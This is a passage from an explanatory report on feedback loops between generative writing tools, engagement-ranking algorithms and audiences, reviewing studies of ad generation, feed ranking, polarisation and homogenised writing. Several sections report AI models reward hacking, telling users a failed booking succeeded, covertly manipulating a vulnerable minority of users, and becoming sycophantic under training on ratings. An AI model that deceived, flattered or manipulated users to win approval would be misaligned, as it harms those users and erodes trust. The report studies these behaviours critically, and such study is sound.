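KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Length is the number of tokens in the text, and *β* and *α* set the size of the two penalties. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its earlier way of writing, and the length penalty counters a tendency to produce longer and longer ads.

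Even with the penalties, after a certain amount of training, the scores could still rise while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model exploits flaws in the reward model instead of writing better. The team used a second reward model and a small set of human judgements to help choose which version to use.

From February to April 2024, Meta tested the chosen version, AdLlama, by randomly assigning 34,849 US advertisers to use either AdLlama or a model that imitated curated ads. Over the ten weeks, the click-through rate was about 3.3% in the AdLlama group and 3.1% in the other group, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296). The size of the increase is uncertain, because the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (an average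 of 19.9 instead of 16.8), but about the same number of ads.

Jiang and colleagues report no measure of truthfulness, so we can't tell whether the extra clicks came with more false claims. They leave diversity to future work. The increase in variations doesn't show whether the ads became more diverse, because an advertiser can write more texts that are all alike. *RELATE* (2026), a later system for writing ads, includes diversity in its reward, along with quality and the rate of conversions, such as purchases.

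AdLlama learned from clicks on text that people had written, in what Jiang and colleagues describe as a single round of training on historical data. They suggest training later versions on the results of AI-written ads, which would create a feedback loop.

### A nearly closed loop at Nextdoor

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, had already come closer to a closed loop in 2023. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses subject lines for emails about users' posts. One candidate line is the first few words of the post, and ChatGPT writes the other. Nextdoor showed the two kinds of line to different groups of users and trained a reward model on which got more clicks. The reward model then chose the line for each email.

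Without a reward model, ChatGPT's lines reduced visits to Nextdoor by 6.5%, or by 2.8% when the prompt told it to extract wording from the post. Visits rose, by 1%, only when a reward model chose between the extracted line and the post's opening words.

Leaving information out of a line can raise its click-through rate. In one test, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" had a click-through rate 56% as high as that of a line that broke off after "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get".

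Nextdoor checked the reward model against new clicks every day and retrained it if its accuracy fell by more than 10%. Clicks on AI-written lines could therefore affect how the reward model selected later lines, but ChatGPT itself didn't change. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the winning lines, the reward model rated the small model's line at least as highly as the post's opening words in 84% of cases. In most of those cases the two lines were identical, because the small model had learned to copy the opening words.

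### Training on users' own ratings

A chatbot can get a response without publishing anything, because its users can rate each reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a company that repeatedly trains a model on such ratings. In each round, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model talked to simulated users, and other language models supplied the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Training made well-rated replies more likely, and the updated model held the next round of conversations.

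The starting model had gone through safety training and rarely misbehaved. Within a few rounds of further training, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft, and to agree with extreme political views. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and rated the good news highly. These behaviours became more extreme as training continued.

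Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy-style conversations with an audience in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and to mislead them, while treating the rest appropriately. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

The simulated users were easier to exploit than most people. Williams and colleagues say the simulated feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting, but argue that it is plausible for at least some minorities of users. Social media posts also differ from private chats because every follower can read the same text. But a vendor that trained one model on likes from many customers' accounts could end up with a model that misleads only the audiences that reward misleading posts.

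In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

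Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively. The rollout finished on April 25, and OpenAI began restoring the old version three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

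This failure involved real users, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to justify its release, so approval in testing was unlikely to reveal a fault that training on approval had caused. A writer has the same problem when using likes to judge a tool that has learned from likes.

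Meta researchers ran a controlled test of a similar kind of training, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They used the heart emoji that people can add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had relative to scores for helpfulness and safety.

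| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The rates of heart reactions come from a live test in which each version answered at least a million prompts. The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100.

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as the average reply. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to someone who was still talking. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

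On these figures, the extra goodbyes would explain only about two of the 28 percentage points. Much of the rest may have come from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where some people may really have preferred the new version. But Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so training on hearts did little to reward accuracy.

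### One round or many

The studies differ in whether the audience was real, whether the model learned from responses to its own text, and how often the training was repeated.

| Study | Audience | Text that earned the response | Training rounds for the writing model | Measure of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Simulated | The model's own | One | Invented numbers |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Real | Various language models' | One at most | Fact-checked claims |
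| Jiang and colleagues | Real | Human advertisers' | One | None reported |
| Zeng and colleagues | Real | ChatGPT's and Nextdoor users' | None in the deployed system | None reported |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated | The model's own | Several | False claims about bookings |
| Han and colleagues | Real | Meta AI's | One | None reported |

None of the six studies combines a real audience with repeated training on the model's own text. The results from real audiences are milder than the worst simulated ones, but the two aren't directly comparable. Williams and colleagues used more rounds and more gullible users, and both differences could have contributed to the escalation they found.

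More rounds of feedback don't always produce more change. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) tested a loop similar to that of a writing tool with popular posts in its prompt. A language model received the best-performing version of a text so far and critiques based on past results, then wrote five alternatives meant to beat it. The first round raised the predicted response, and later rounds added little.

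Those predictions came from a reward model, which, if fixed, can score only the features it has already learned. Once the text has most of the features it scores highly, there is little left to gain. Continuing to collect new reactions could reveal further ways to win approval, including ones that earlier reward models missed. Nextdoor's retraining rule allows for this, and Jiang and colleagues hope that a continuously updated AdLlama would discover new trends.

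Repeated training could also weaken a penalty like AdLlama's, which discourages a model from moving away from a reference model. This would happen if a company used the latest version as the reference in each round instead of the original model. Repeated selection has a similar effect in the theory of Ferbach and colleagues.

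## What do ranking algorithms add to the loop?

A ranking algorithm determines who sees a post on most platforms, and only those people can like it. The algorithm learns from reactions to posts it has already shown, so it has its own feedback loop. A writing tool that copies popular posts is therefore learning from like counts that the ranking algorithm helped produce.

### How a feed learns from its own choices

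Platforms rank posts because nobody could read all of them. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people on X write about 400 million posts a day, and each person reads only a few hundred. The platform removes clearly illegal material, selects candidate posts for each user, and ranks them into a timeline with adverts in between. Its income depends on attention, so the posts it ranks highest are usually those the user seems most likely to react to.

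The ranking algorithm, or ranker, bases those predictions on past reactions. It shows some posts, records who clicked, liked or replied, and retrains on the new records. But it gets no reactions to posts it didn't show. Suppose 3% of readers would like each of two posts, but the ranker predicts 3% for the first and 2% for the second. If it always shows the post with the higher estimate, it will keep confirming that estimate and never collect the reactions it needs to correct the other one.

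Researchers were modelling such loops before generative writing tools became common. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated a recommender that learned from users who were already following its recommendations. The users' choices became more alike, with no matching gain in how well the choices suited them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied users whose interests shift in response to what they see. Those interests could become extreme, though showing some items at random and steadily adding new ones slowed this shift.

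### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. When an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may take that road and jam it. When a platform predicts that people will watch a video for a long time, it displays the video prominently, and people watch it for longer. The platform then retrains on those viewing times.

Earlier theory guaranteed that such retraining would settle down only if the model's influence on the outcome was small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that it can settle even when that influence is very large. He assumes that the average reaction to an item *x* is

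*α* × *f*\*(*x*) + *β* × *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the ranker's current prediction, and *β* is how strongly that prediction affects the reaction. The stable signal, *f*\*(*x*), is the part of the reaction that would be the same whatever the ranker did, and *α* is its weight. If each retraining minimises the squared error plus a penalty *δ* on large predictions, the next prediction is

*f*′(*x*) = (*α* × *f*\*(*x*) + *β* × *f*(*x*)) / (1 + *δ*)

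In Hardt's example, 90% of a click results from the ranker's display and 10% from the item's quality. With *α* = 0.1, *β* = 0.9 and no penalty, each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining difference between the ranker's predictions and the item's quality. About half of the difference is left after seven rounds and 12% after 20. The ranker eventually orders items by quality, no matter how inaccurate its initial predictions were.

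If *β* is greater than 1, the predictions keep growing and always depend on the starting values. A penalty larger than *β* − 1 prevents this, as does rescaling the predictions after every round. Hardt proves that in both cases the ranker still ends up with the right order, although its predicted numbers may be wrong.

That reassuring result holds only if the feedback is equally strong for every item. When the strength varies, each item's prediction settles at its stable part divided by 1 + *δ* − *β*, using that item's *β*. For example, a calm post may have more to offer, but a provocative one may gain more from a prominent place because each reply attracts others.

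| Post | Stable part of the reaction | Feedback strength (*β*) | Final prediction, no penalty | Final prediction, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Provocative | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.62 |

Without a penalty, the ranker permanently puts the provocative post first. A penalty of 1 restores the right order in this example, because it makes the difference in feedback strength matter less.

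The theorem also assumes that the ranker keeps showing every kind of item at least occasionally and has unlimited data. The stable signal can be something other than quality. If people reliably react to insults anywhere in a feed, the ranker will converge on that reaction just as surely as it would on quality.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train on a mixture of real text and their own output, with the real text as the stable signal. If five sevenths of each new batch is generated, the gap between the model and the real text shrinks to five sevenths of its previous size each round, leaving about 3% of the original gap after ten rounds. If the model keeps all its old data, it recovers much more slowly, and halving the remaining gap requires running the loop for roughly 11 times as long as it has already run. These formulas ignore sampling error and assume faithful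 copying. They suggest that a writer whose archive has already drifted would recover sooner with a tool that learns only from recent posts, provided that some of those posts are written without the tool's help.

### How the two loops join

For a writing tool, the stable signal would be the posts the writer wrote without its help. A tool that imitates only popular posts weakens that signal, because it leaves out any unaided post that the feed showed to too few readers.

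Suppose one post reaches 8,000 people and 1% of them like it, while another reaches 2,000 and 2% like it. The first gets 80 likes and the second gets 40, so a tool that goes by likes will copy the first, even though a smaller share of its readers liked it. Dividing likes by views would fix this case, but it wouldn't correct for a post's position in the feed, or for the fact that the ranking algorithm may show posts to the people most likely to approve of them.

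*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of position by simulation. Its 13,835 simulated users, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read feeds of 40 real posts in each of 20 rounds. One group saw two extra news posts at random positions and averaged 0.23 actions on news per round, such as likes or reposts. Another group saw the same two posts in the first and third positions and averaged 1.62, about seven times as many. People might respond to position more or less strongly than a language model, which reads a whole feed in one pass. Still, the experiment shows how a tool could credit a post's writing for engagement that came from its placement.

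Even a modest boost from the ranker can speed up selection. In the earlier example, a tool keeps the more popular of two random posts. Suppose plain posts average 20 likes and provocative ones 22. If readers decide independently, the provocative post wins about 62% of mixed pairs, and provocative posts grow from 10% of the samples to half in ten rounds. If the ranker responds to the extra likes by giving provocative posts 25% more views, their average rises to 27.5 likes, and they win 86% of mixed pairs and reach half of the samples in four rounds.

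The writer's statistics would look the same if readers had come to like provocative posts more. The tool would then produce more of them, which would give the ranker more to show and more reactions to learn from.

### What engagement ranking promotes

The best evidence on what a real ranker favours comes from a February 2023 audit of Twitter, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In the audit, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranker would have shown them. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Around that time, the ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

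Participants rated tweets from both sets in random order. The table gives the difference between the ranker's selection and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the ranker chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than those readers would have seen in date order, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. They left readers feeling worse about the other side. Readers said they wanted these political tweets less than the date-ordered ones, although they slightly preferred the ranker's choices for tweets in general.

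Milli and colleagues also reordered the roughly 20 tweets per person by whether the reader said they wanted more like them. The new timelines were less angry and less partisan. But they contained about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as before, and the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by those opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Asking readers what they value would therefore not stop a tool from learning to please one camp. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply, and readers did not get more tweets from their own side.

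Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared 715 US users' feeds with the values those users said they held, such as tradition, caring and security. Posts from accounts users followed reflected their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values the ranker amplified correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

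Replies may explain part of the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to things they disagreed with. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a cycle in which people reply to posts that offend them, the ranker shows them more such posts, and they reply again. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement covers only 961 labelled events from 149 people, and few of those events were replies. Still, a writing tool that treats every reply as a sign of success would also mistake objections for approval.

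### Experiments that re-ranked real feeds

Unlike audits, which describe a ranker's choices, experiments can change them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. One experiment moved these posts down the feed and another added more of them.

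People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than a control group did, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that narrowly exclude zero.

The changes in engagement weren't statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues take this as a sign that any effect is small, but in the group that saw more hostile posts, the repost rate was 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in its control group. A study of this size could miss a commercially important difference.

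They also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. The second finding seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, although the two studies defined hostility differently and took place more than a year apart. If the pattern holds, a tool that learns from engagement might post more about politics without becoming more hostile.

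Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They assigned 9,386 people to keep their usual feeds or use one of five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some of the rankers promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one added articles from reliable news sources.

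Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes, so X's own ranker was evidently not maximising the time these people spent there. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The study found no significant effect on the other planned outcomes, including news knowledge and well-being.

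Switching a ranker off may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 US users to keep either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement and shifted opinions on current political issues 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It also raised the share who followed at least one conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, partly because people continued to follow accounts the ranker had led them to.

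Neither switch significantly changed hostility between parties, whereas the interventions that targeted particular kinds of post did. Both findings can be true, because a chronological feed can still contain many hostile posts from accounts the reader follows.

A writing tool's archive could preserve a ranker's influence the way a list of followed accounts does. If a vendor stopped favouring popular posts, the archive would still hold the posts the tool wrote while that preference was in place.

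All these experiments changed what a limited number of readers saw, so the people writing the posts had little reason to change what they wrote. Stray and colleagues expect the effects to be larger if a whole platform changed its ranker and creators adapted. Milli and colleagues point out that years of engagement ranking may already have changed what people write, including the tweets in their chronological comparison. None of the experiments tested how writing tools would adapt.

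### People also learn from likes

There is evidence that human authors adapt to the likes and shares they receive. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to detect moral outrage and analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. When a user's outraged tweets received twice the usual likes and shares, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted.

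The analysis adjusted for how often people tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week and the feedback on their other tweets. A news event could still raise both the likes for outrage and the next day's outrage, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. In the first, participants chose between an outraged and a neutral political tweet 30 times, trying to get as many likes as possible. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as the task went on. This shows that people can learn to express outrage from likes, although the participants were posting other people's words and had an incentive to seek approval.

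Writers can therefore drift towards what the audience rewards even without a generative tool. A comparison of a writer's posts before and after adopting one would have to allow for this drift. A writer's unaided posts are also a less reliable anchor than they appear, because likes may have shaped them too.

But people respond to likes differently from a simple writing tool. In the Twitter data, users with a longer posting history reacted less to recent feedback. So did users in politically extreme networks, perhaps because they had already learned what their network expected. A tool that picks the top posts from its latest 30 would stay equally sensitive to likes no matter how long it had been posting.

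### Do search and recommendation systems prefer AI text?

Regardless of its popularity, text might rank higher simply because a machine wrote it. Source bias is a tendency to rank AI-written text above human text with the same meaning. Most of the evidence concerns retrievers, the part of a search system that finds relevant passages. Term-based retrievers match words, while neural retrievers compare embeddings.

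*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which neural retrievers ranked AI text above human-written text, but term-based ones did not consistently rank either higher. One proposed explanation is that AI text is easier for language models to predict.

More recent work suggests that the bias depends on how a retriever was trained. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tests 13 neural retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with AI-written passages of the same meaning. Some of the retrievers had learned from examples of queries and relevant passages, some had trained without such labels, and some were general-purpose embedding models. The bias score covers the top five results and runs from −1, when all are AI passages, to 1, when all are human. The study also takes retrievers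 trained without labels and fine-tunes them on search data, which, as the title indicates, can make them favour AI text.

This matters for writing tools that search an archive for relevant posts, because many of them use neural retrievers. Suppose half of an archive is tool-written, and the retriever is one and a half times as likely to pick a tool-written post as an equally relevant human one. About 60% of the samples in the prompt would then be tool-written, even if the tool ignored likes. Nobody appears to have measured this in a personal archive, where the tool's posts imitate the writer's and may be harder for a retriever to distinguish. A vendor could test its own retriever by comparing the tool-written share of an archive with the tool-written share of the samples retrieved from it.

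Source bias in search may not carry over to social media feeds, because a feed's ranker predicts reactions rather than finding relevant passages. In the study by Wu and colleagues, AI-like posts on LinkedIn received slightly more engagement, but engagement counts don't reveal how much of that came from readers liking the posts and how much from the ranker showing them to more people.

### Polarisation without engagement ranking

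Ranking algorithms may get too much of the blame. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simulated platform where 500 AI agents, with personas drawn from a US election survey, could post, repost and follow one another. In the basic version, the agents formed partisan groups, a few accounts gained most of the followers, and more partisan agents received slightly more attention.

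Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. However, in the basic version, half of each timeline consisted of posts from accounts the agent didn't follow, and the platform favoured posts with many reposts. A second version, which showed those posts in date order, is the fairer test.

Replacing engagement ranking with date order made attention much more equal. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when every account has the same number and close to 1 when a single account has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The most-followed account had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But about 92% of agents' follows in the basic version were within the same political group, and the change did not reduce that share. The correlation between partisanship and attention, which had been weak (about 0.1), grew stronger.

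In this simulation, engagement ranking caused much of the inequality but wasn't needed for the partisan division. Language models can exaggerate the politics of the people they imitate, so these agents may have divided more sharply than people would. The result still suggests that a writing tool could become more partisan even on a platform without engagement ranking, if it learned from likes from followers who already agreed with the writer.

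### Share of supply and share of exposure

A ranker can also limit the audience for AI-made material. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reports that fully AI-generated tracks make up more than half of its uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. Uploads measure supply, or what people publish, while streams measure exposure, or what an audience hears.

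Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and new uploads compete with decades of older music, so the gap doesn't prove that listeners dislike AI music. Even the small share of streams overstates real listening, since up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Still, Deezer's figures show that a large volume of generated material need not reach many people if a platform can detect it and chooses not to promote it.

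For a writing tool, the share that matters depends on how the tool learns. If it copies from the whole archive, a post that nobody saw counts as much as a popular one, so the drift would not slow even if the platform hid every AI-written post. If it copies only popular posts, hiding the AI-written ones would keep them out of the samples, and posts the writer wrote without the tool would take their place.

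## Do different people's posts become more alike?

A writing tool can make each user's posts more varied while making different users' posts more alike. Suppose 100 writers each post about a single subject, different from everyone else's. They all adopt a tool that often suggests lessons from failure, and soon half of every writer's posts are on that subject. The table gives the chance that two posts picked at random have different subjects.

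| Where the two posts come from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The same writer | 0% | 50% |
| Two different writers | 100% | 75% |
| Anywhere in the group | 99% | 75% |

Each writer now covers two subjects instead of one and may feel that the tool has helped. People who follow several of these writers are worse off, because half of what they read is about failure. A writer who looks only at their own account can't see this change. It also differs from the loss of rare habits in one writer's archive, which can happen even if nobody else uses that writer's tool.

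Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported early on that generative AI enhances individual creativity but makes new content less diverse overall.

### Two measures of likeness

The most common measure uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrieval tools compare to find related posts. The similarity of two texts is usually the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Distance is 1 minus similarity.

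Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Say Ana's post is (1, 0), Ben's is (0.6, 0.8) and Carla's is (0.8, 0.6). The similarities are 0.6 for Ana and Ben, 0.8 for Ana and Carla, and 0.96 for Ben and Carla, so the average distance is 0.21. If Ben's next post has the same embedding as Carla's, the average distance falls to 0.13. The same calculation on several posts by one person measures the variety within that person's work.

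A second measure counts shared phrases. "Failure taught me more than success" and "Failure taught me more than school" each contain four three-word sequences and share three of them. "Losing showed me what winning never could" shares none, although an embedding would probably place it close to the other two. Embeddings can therefore detect repeated ideas that phrase counts miss. But they also respond to subject, language and length, so a high similarity doesn't always mean that two people expressed the same idea.

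### Shared models and shared samples

Many writing tools send their prompts to models from the same few companies. Each model has default writing habits, and accounts that start with very different styles can move towards the same habits.

In the earlier estimate of this pull, a writer who opened half their posts with a question would do so about 17% of the time after the tool's posts had replaced the window six times. A writer who never opened with a question would by then do so about 8% of the time, because the model's default was 10%. The difference between the two would shrink from 50 percentage points to nine.

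The two accounts wouldn't become identical, because chance still affects a window of 30 posts. On the same assumptions, two accounts with the same expected rate would typically differ by roughly ten points at any moment. That difference would be due to chance and would no longer reflect who was writing.

Exaggeration has the opposite effect. Where it outweighs the pull of the default, a tool that caricatures its users could make their posts less alike. Both effects could also occur at once. If models make neutral users take sides, as they did in the study by Nudo and colleagues, accounts in one political camp might come to resemble each other while the camps move further apart. An average across all accounts could hide both changes.

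Tools can also make accounts more alike by learning from the same popular posts. Suppose every customer's prompt contains their latest 25 posts, all written by the tool, plus the same five viral posts. If the tool copies its examples faithfully, the difference between any two writers shrinks by a sixth each time new posts replace the 25. The difference halves after about four replacements, or 20 weeks at five posts a week. Choosing new viral posts every week wouldn't prevent this, because all the accounts would still share the same examples. Recommender systems, which can make people's choices more alike, may add to the effect by showing many writers the same posts to imitate.

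If each writer's tool learns from that writer's own popular posts, different writers' posts are less likely to become alike when their audiences differ. A tool that favours what accountants like would select different posts from one that favours what gardeners like, even if both use the same underlying model. But if all audiences respond to the same thing, such as a request for comments, the posts would still become more alike.

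### Suggestions to Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested what happens when people from two cultures write with the same model. They recruited 60 Indian and 58 American participants online and randomly assigned them to write with or without autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions appeared whenever a participant paused, and the participant could accept them with one key or keep typing.

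Everyone wrote four short texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, meant to bring out less visible values, such as how people address someone senior.

The suggestions made both groups more productive, though the Americans gained more. The suggestions also led the Indian participants to write more like the Americans. Their content changed, for example by shifting towards Western foods. Their style changed too, and they described their own food and festivals more as a Western outsider might.

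Agarwal and colleagues randomly assigned Indians and Americans to write with or without suggestions, which let them separate the effect of the suggestions from existing differences between the two nationalities. But the groups were small, with 24 to 36 people in each. GPT-4o also had none of the participants' earlier writing to imitate. A tool with 200 of someone's posts would probably get their favourite festival right, but it might still describe the festival in the model's usual way. In a feedback loop, the tool would then use that description as a sample of how the person writes.

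### How alike are the models?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found strong similarities between models, which may limit how far a mix of tools could keep writers' posts different. Its main results cover 25 models, each of which answered the same 100 requests 50 times at settings that encourage variety. The requests had no single right answer and were based on real conversations with chatbots.

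Two models from different companies, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. Two models in the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Average similarity was also high, but its meaning depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests as a reference point. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison, the similarity of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. They took these answers from 43 of the original study's models.

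| Pair of answers | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | About 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 (average, depending on the models) | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same request, same model | Above 0.8 in 79% of cases (average) | Jiang and colleagues |

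Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same language and at a similar length, but this doesn't explain all of it. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas.

The original study's best-known example was metaphors for time. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 more recent models for one, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have also used the river image since ancient Greece, and neither study measured how often people would choose it today, so we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than those of the writers they might replace.

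A tool may narrow its output further if it uses another model to choose between drafts. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally good and among answers they disagreed about. If several drafts would please readers equally, such a judge could still keep choosing the same type for every customer.

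### Can better prompts keep writers apart?

Small changes to a prompt can increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings of their request for a metaphor, such as asking for an original one without clichés. Variety increased most when they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

The team measured variety by effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. With the poet prompt, effective rank rose by 66% within each model's answers, from 17.4 to 28.9. Between the models' average answers, it rose by only 26%, from 6.5 to 8.1, and a measure based on average distance showed no clear gain between models. The most common idea's share of the answers that the team could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the team didn't test whether the new metaphors were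 good.

So a vendor that gave every customer the same instruction to be original might make each account's posts more varied without making the accounts easier to tell apart. Giving the tool samples of each customer's own posts is more likely to make the accounts distinguishable, because the samples differ between customers.

Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity if the models were trained on similar data in similar ways. A writer who switches tools to get a different style could end up with much the same one.

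### When models learn from each other's output

Published posts can also connect tools with different users and models. For example, company B might collect a post written by company A's tool and train its next model on it. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) tested such an exchange and found both a benefit and a drawback.

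In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Both learned from the same collection of books, but one also learned from science questions and the other from school maths problems. Over 15 generations, the researchers pooled the new text from both models for the next round of training. The table compares the first and last generations. Lower error is better, and similarity is the cosine measure described above.

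| Measure | No generated text | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's error on maths | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Maths model's error on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Similarity of the models' science text | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.88 | 0.73 → 0.86 |
| Similarity of their maths text | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
| Similarity of their book text | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.64 | 0.50 → 0.58 |

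When half the training text was generated, each model improved at the other's subject and stayed about as good at its own. When all of it was generated, the maths model's error on maths rose from 1.2 to 1.9. The models therefore learned best from a mixture that kept some of the original data.

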